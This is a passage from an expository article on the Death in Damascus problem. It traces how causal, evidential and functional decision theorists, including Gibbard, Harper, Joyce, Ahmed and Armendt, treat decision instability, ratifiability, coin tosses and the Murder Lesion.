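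Deliberation may therefore end in a stable state of indecision. In the blog post *Dicing with death*, Wolfgang Schwarz says that someone who follows CDT can't rationally resolve to stay in Damascus or, for parallel reasons, to go to Aleppo. The man will still be in one of the two cities tomorrow, and if he learns tonight which one, the other will look 98 points better.

### Adding a cost of travel

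In the symmetric case a follower of EDT is no better guided than a follower of CDT, since both cities have a V of 1. A small cost of travel changes this. Armendt credits Reed Richter's 1984 article "Rationality Revisited" with a version that has an incentive against travelling. Suppose, on the scale used above, that the journey to Aleppo costs 1:

| | The book names Damascus | The book names Aleppo |
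|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Go to Aleppo | 99 | −1 |

V(Aleppo) falls to 0, while V(Damascus) is still 1. EDT now favours staying, because the man will almost certainly die either way and staying spares him the journey.

Very little changes for CDT. U(Aleppo) becomes 98 − 98x, and U(Damascus) is still 1 + 98x. They are equal when 196x = 97, so the tie moves from x = 0.5 to about 0.495. Neither act is ratifiable, since going has a U of 98 and staying 1 on the supposition that he has decided to stay, while staying has a U of 99 and going 0 on the supposition that he has decided to go.

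Only a very large penalty for travelling would remove the instability. If the journey lowers the man's payoff by c, then once he supposes that he has decided to stay, going has a U of 99 − c and staying has a U of 1. Staying therefore becomes ratifiable only when c is at least 98, which makes the journey almost as bad as death. A smaller penalty only changes the probability of going at which the two options tie. With a penalty of 50, they tie when that probability is about 0.245.

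Harper's version gives the man a reason to stay, rather than a reason not to travel, by adding 5 to both outcomes in Damascus for the chance to visit his mother. Harper writes that a deliberating man would still get stuck at a credence of one half, but this doesn't follow from his numbers. With nearly perfect predictions, U at one half is −45 for staying and −50 for going, so staying still looks better. The two tie when the credence in staying is 0.525. Harper also considers how the man should randomise to guarantee himself the best result against any strategy Death might use, and one half is the right answer to that question.

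The symmetry also breaks if the predictions are more accurate for one city than for the other, as Armendt suggests. Suppose travel is free, and the predictions are right 99% of the time about people who go to Aleppo but only 90% of the time about people who stay in Damascus. Then V(Damascus) is 10 and V(Aleppo) is 1, so EDT favours staying. The two cities still have equal U when x, the probability of going to Aleppo, is about 0.449, and neither city is ratifiable.

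Richter used this kind of asymmetry to argue that EDT is the better theory. In his example, which Harper reports, the agent and a partner each choose between two options, and the agent expects the partner to make the same choice. If both pick the first option they get 10 each, if they pick differently they get 100 each, and if both pick the second they lose 1,000 each. Richter thinks the agent should obviously pick the first option to avoid the heavy loss. But once the agent supposes that he has picked it, he expects his partner to have done the same, and switching to the second option would then get him 100 instead of 10. The first option is therefore unratifiable, and the two options have equal U only when the agent's credence in picking the first is about 0.924. This example is a harder case for CDT than one with a small travel cost, because under CDT the agent can't settle on the first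 option, even though only that option protects him from the heavy loss if he is right about his partner.

Many retellings of Death in Damascus now include a cost of travel, so readers who first meet the case in one of them may assume the original had one too. Khan, for example, gives survival a value of 10 and subtracts 1 for the journey. *Statistical Death in Damascus*, an online post, goes further and says that in the "original" problem Death is a perfect predictor and the man can flee for $1. In Gibbard and Harper's version, Death relies on predictions that are only highly reliable. The man buys a camel, but its price plays no part in the problem.

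## What Gibbard and Harper concluded, and how each later answered the puzzle

Gibbard and Harper concluded in 1978 that anything that leads the man to expect to be in one city also gives him reason to think he would live longer in the other. Armendt says they used the case to illustrate a general issue, the stability of rational choices. They published it in a paper that defended maximizing U, so they evidently didn't think the instability refuted that rule.

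In 1986, Harper called situations in which no act is ratifiable "genuinely pathological" and said he had no qualms about CDT making no recommendation in them. On this view, the fault lies in the man's predicament. But Harper thought the original case was less hopeless, because the man might be able to decide by tossing a coin.

A man who maximizes V has no trouble with instability because, as Harper notes, the two cities tie for him. Neither Harper nor Gibbard counts this in EDT's favour. Gibbard gave his reason in 2022. His "proper comparability dictum" requires someone choosing between two acts to assess both with the same credences. A man who maximizes V breaks this rule, because he assesses Aleppo with the credences he would have if he were going there, and Damascus with the credences he would have if he were staying. Gibbard admits that people who find EDT reasonable will reject the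 dictum, so it is more a statement of the disagreement than a way to settle it. The man also can't use it to choose a city, because his credences still shift as he decides.

### Tossing a coin

Harper answered in 1986 that the man should give each city an equal chance. Suppose Death can predict that he will toss a fair coin, but not how it will land. If life is worth 100 and death 0, the toss is worth 50 whichever city the book names. Once the man has decided to toss, he has no reason to think the book names one city rather than the other, so staying and going also have a U of 50 each. No option has a higher U than the toss, so the toss is ratifiable.

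A biased device fails this test. Harper assumes that Death will look in Damascus if he foresees a device that favours Damascus. A man who has decided to use a device with a 60% chance of keeping him there would then expect 40 from using it and 100 from simply leaving.

Mixed strategies matter to Harper because he thinks only ratifiable acts are rational, and without mixtures that requirement can lead to terrible advice. He takes an example from Skyrms in which a very good predictor hides money under three shells:

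| | Predicted: shell 1 | Predicted: shell 2 | Predicted: shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Take shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Take shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Shell 1 is the only ratifiable choice of a single shell, and it pays ten cents. But a mixture of the other two is also ratifiable. If the agent takes shell 2 with probability two thirds and shell 3 with probability one third, and thinks the predictions follow the same odds, both shells have a U of about $73.

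Harper adds that the man in Damascus may not need a coin. If his reasoning leaves him equally inclined to stay and to go, he becomes a chance device himself. Schwarz finds this kind of model implausible when someone can predict how the indecision will turn out, and he uses Death in Damascus as his example. Gibbard pointed out in 1992 that a powerful enough observer could also predict the output of a pseudo-random device, which only mimics chance. Harper replies that quantum random number generators are now available.

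Gibbard's main objection is that the man gains no reason to toss even a perfect coin. He made it in a 1992 paper, "Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies", which Harper quotes at length. Once the man adopts the 50-50 strategy, staying for certain, going for certain and any other mixture all look just as good to him. The strategy is therefore only *weakly* self-ratifying. Its one distinction is that the man could adopt it without coming to prefer something else, and it's unclear why that should matter to someone who judges acts by their expected utility.

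Gibbard found the same difficulty in a case about smoking. A gene makes smoking cause cancer and also makes people reckless enough to smoke. If you smoke, you probably have the gene and should have refrained, but if you refrain, you could probably have smoked safely. Some intermediate chance of smoking is self-ratifying, but again only weakly.

The problem extends to zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The standard solution to such a game often requires both players to randomize. Gibbard suggested that what matters is each player having the right credences about what the other will do. If Jane's options look equally good to her, she can simply pick one. He admitted he didn't know how to turn this into a fully satisfactory theory.

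In 1985 Paul Weirich published a version of the case that removes the coin's advantage. As Armendt reports it, Death would know if the man used a mixed strategy, and would break off his other appointments to find him wherever he was. Tossing the coin would then cause the man's death, and he would have done better to pick a city without tossing, so he has no ratifiable option. Armendt accepts that a coin toss may be a good idea in the ordinary case, but warns against claiming to solve a decision problem by adding options to it. If the man has no coin, Harper's advice doesn't help him unless his own indecision can randomize his choice.

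### Paying for the coin

In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed turned the coin into an objection to CDT, by putting a price on it. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, retells the case with a merchant who offers the man a fair toss for a small fee. Death has predicted whether the man will accept, but can't predict the toss. Suppose the fee is 1, on the scale where life is worth 100, and let p be the man's credence that the book names Aleppo. Then

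U(Aleppo) = 100(1 − p)

U(Damascus) = 100p

U(coin) = 50 − 1 = 49.

The first two always add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. A follower of CDT will therefore never buy the toss, whatever he believes about the book and however small the fee.

Yet if the predictions are right 99% of the time, half of the people who buy the toss live, compared with one in a hundred of those who just choose a city. The V of the toss is 49, and the V of each city is 1. Ahmed calls CDT's advice to refuse the toss "absurd".

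The philosopher James M. Joyce replied in a 2018 paper, which Harper quotes. Joyce imagines a perfect predictor and grants that whichever city the man chooses, choosing it will cause his death. He still denies that the man should pay for the coin, because the *other* city would save him, and would do so more reliably than a coin. But the man doesn't yet know which city that is. Once he has taken account of all his evidence, he gives the book an even chance of naming either, so Joyce estimates that each city already offers him a one-half chance of survival, the same as the coin toss.

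Joyce's reply depends largely on what "offers" means here. He describes the one half as the man's credence that he lives, conditional on any of the three acts. For the two cities, that figure is the probability of a counterfactual, as explained above. The man's chance of living given that he goes to either city is zero if the predictor is perfect. Joyce's reply is therefore consistent, but it relies on the way of assessing acts that Ahmed rejects.

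Joyce also gives a case in which he thinks CDT does recommend paying. The man will face the usual choice later, but can pay now to leave it to a coin. If the predictor foresaw that he would pay, it rolled a die to decide where to send its assassins. Otherwise, it predicted his destination as usual. The man's later choice isn't yet under his control, and if the predictor expected him to refuse, that choice will match its prediction and kill him. He should therefore pay now for an even chance of surviving.

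This is right for most of the credences he might have, but a little instability remains. If he becomes sure that he will pay, he must think that the predictor rolled the die, and then refusing would give him the same even chance without the fee. With a fee of 1, refusing has the higher U once he is more than 98% sure that the predictor expected him to pay.

Lu defends CDT differently, by questioning the story. We need some explanation of why an adversary with fantastic predictive power can't predict a coin, and Lu argues that once we have one, it becomes unclear whether paying is still intuitively right. He concludes that a defender of CDT may reasonably accept the odd-looking verdict. But the story can be made coherent if we suppose that Death reads the man's choices from his character and that the coin is truly random. Someone who finds it obvious that the man should pay may well still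 find it obvious after hearing this explanation.

Others conclude that CDT needs replacing. Lu lists 2017 papers by Nate Soares and Benjamin Levinstein, and by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, among those that accept Ahmed's objection and offer a new theory. Under their functional decision theory, an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results wherever that procedure is used. Death's prediction depends on the man's procedure, so on this theory he should not treat the book's entry as fixed when he compares the cities. If his procedure leads to Aleppo, the book probably names Aleppo. Both cities are then about equally deadly, paying for the coin is worthwhile, and the instability disappears. The theory's supporters conclude that the instability came from CDT's mistake about what depends on the choice. Gibbard and Harper could answer that nothing the man does now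 will change what is in the book.

### Harper's doubts in 2022

By 2022 Harper had spent more than thirty years defending the view that only ratifiable acts are rational. Joyce's arguments made him consider giving it up, though he still had reservations.

Harper says the predictor's perfect reliability would still make him unwilling to just pick Aleppo or Damascus. He also finds it hard to dismiss the paid coin toss's advantage of being ratifiable. But the paid toss is not ratifiable by his own 1986 definition. Once the man has decided to pay, one of the cities has a U of at least 50, whatever he believes about the book, while the toss has a U of 49. The free toss is ratifiable only because it ties with everything else, and any fee breaks the tie. In Ahmed's case, then, none of the three options is ratifiable. Harper's unwillingness to pick a city may be sensible, but his definition of ratifiability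 doesn't support it.

His other reservation is mathematical and comes from the Murder Lesion, a problem the philosopher Andy Egan devised in 2007 as a counterexample to CDT. In Joyce's version, you are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant, and you may have a brain lesion that makes people more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. Harper and his collaborator Sona Ghosh set the utilities at 40 for shooting and hitting, 30 for not shooting, and 0 for shooting and missing. Deliberation then settles where you give yourself a 25% chance of having the lesion, and every option has a U of 30.

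Joyce argues that the U of an option at this point already reflects how good the option would look after each decision you might make, weighted by the probability of that decision. Ghosh writes this out as three equations in an appendix to Harper's chapter. Let s be the probability that you decide to shoot, n the probability that you decide not to, and m the probability that you decide on a mixed strategy with a 9/28 chance of shooting (about 32%). With rounded figures, the equations are:

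13.33s + 30m + 37.89n = 30 (for shooting)

24.64s + 30m + 32.54n = 30 (for the mixed strategy)

30s + 30m + 30n = 30 (for not shooting)

Ghosh's software returned a single solution, m = 1, with s and n both zero. Harper took this to show that Joyce's own conditions imply picking the mixed strategy, even though all the options have the same expected utility. He thought the result was a reason to explore ratifiability further.

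The equations don't imply this. The second is exactly 9/28 of the first plus 19/28 of the third, so it adds no information. This is no accident, because the mixed strategy consists of shooting with a probability of 9/28 and not shooting with a probability of 19/28, and its expected utility is always the corresponding average of theirs. Two independent equations can't fix three unknowns. The solutions are

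n = 19s/9 and m = 1 − 28s/9, for any s from 0 to 9/28.

This range runs from being certain to pick the mixed strategy to being certain not to pick it, in which case you shoot with a probability of about 0.32. The full range solves the exact equations, and the single answer comes from rounding. Ghosh came across the other solutions when she changed one coefficient in its thirteenth decimal place, and a footnote wrongly attributes them to the software's sensitivity to rounding. Since these solutions are exact, Joyce's conditions are compatible with simply picking one of the tied options, and this reservation gives Harper no reason to keep his requirement.

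### When the man may stop deliberating

In his reply to Ahmed, Joyce assumes that the man has reached an even credence about the book. Skyrms's proofs, described above, show that deliberation can take him there. Skyrms illustrates shortening one's jumps with a problem in which the two acts tie when the agent's credence in one of them is 0.8. An agent whose credence starts at 0.5 goes to 1, then to 0, notices the circle and starts to move only half as far as before. The credence then goes to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, which is past the tie, so the steps shorten again.

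Skyrms's shortening can be essential for convergence. In Ghosh's computer runs of the Murder Lesion, the credence in shooting ended up alternating between about 7% and 86% under one standard updating rule. The same rule converged once she added the shortening.

These results show where deliberation leads, but not whether the man must reach that point before he acts. Joyce thinks he must, as long as he loses nothing by thinking further. In Joyce's view, nobody should act on an assessment that leaves out relevant evidence they could get without losing anything. He compares someone who does to a blackjack player who takes another card without looking at the one lying face down. The man's own inclinations are evidence about which city is in the book. If he starts out fairly sure that he will stay, Aleppo looks better, but that assessment is out of date as soon as he notices that he is now inclined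 to leave.

Armendt, who ties CDT's advice to the agent's current beliefs, thinks the theory needs no such addition. If the man has to act before his credences change, leaving is the rational choice. Deliberation usually takes time, if nothing else, and it can be rational to cut it short. Armendt uses the same point against Egan, who thinks it irrational to shoot in the Murder Lesion and faults CDT for recommending it. CDT does favour shooting on the agent's initial beliefs, but by the time she expects to miss, her beliefs have changed and CDT favours not shooting.

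In practice the two views differ little. Someone who sees that deliberation will end in a tie can skip the intermediate steps, and Armendt advises them to "just pick". He accepts that the man will have grounds for regret whichever city he picks, but doesn't think this makes the choice irrational. The disagreement over timing doesn't affect Ahmed's objection either, because the paid coin has a lower U than at least one city at every stage of deliberation. Armendt's defence explains why CDT's advice may properly change, but anyone who thinks the man should obviously buy the coin will find the advice wrong throughout.

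Gibbard has not settled on an answer. In his 2022 reply to Harper, he says he is "baffled about what to say about decision instability". He is also puzzled by cases where the ratifiable strategy only ties for best, which also worried him in 1992. He rejects Egan's objection to CDT because he thinks it breaks the comparability dictum, but he is inclined to agree with Egan that an agent should sometimes consider what she will learn from doing the act.

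Fusco, writing in the same volume, denies this. She argues that how things will look just after the act has no practical importance. Gibbard allows that she may be right, and says that if she is, the Damascus story would no longer pose a paradox. The man would know that he was about to change his mind about the book, and could ignore that when deciding.
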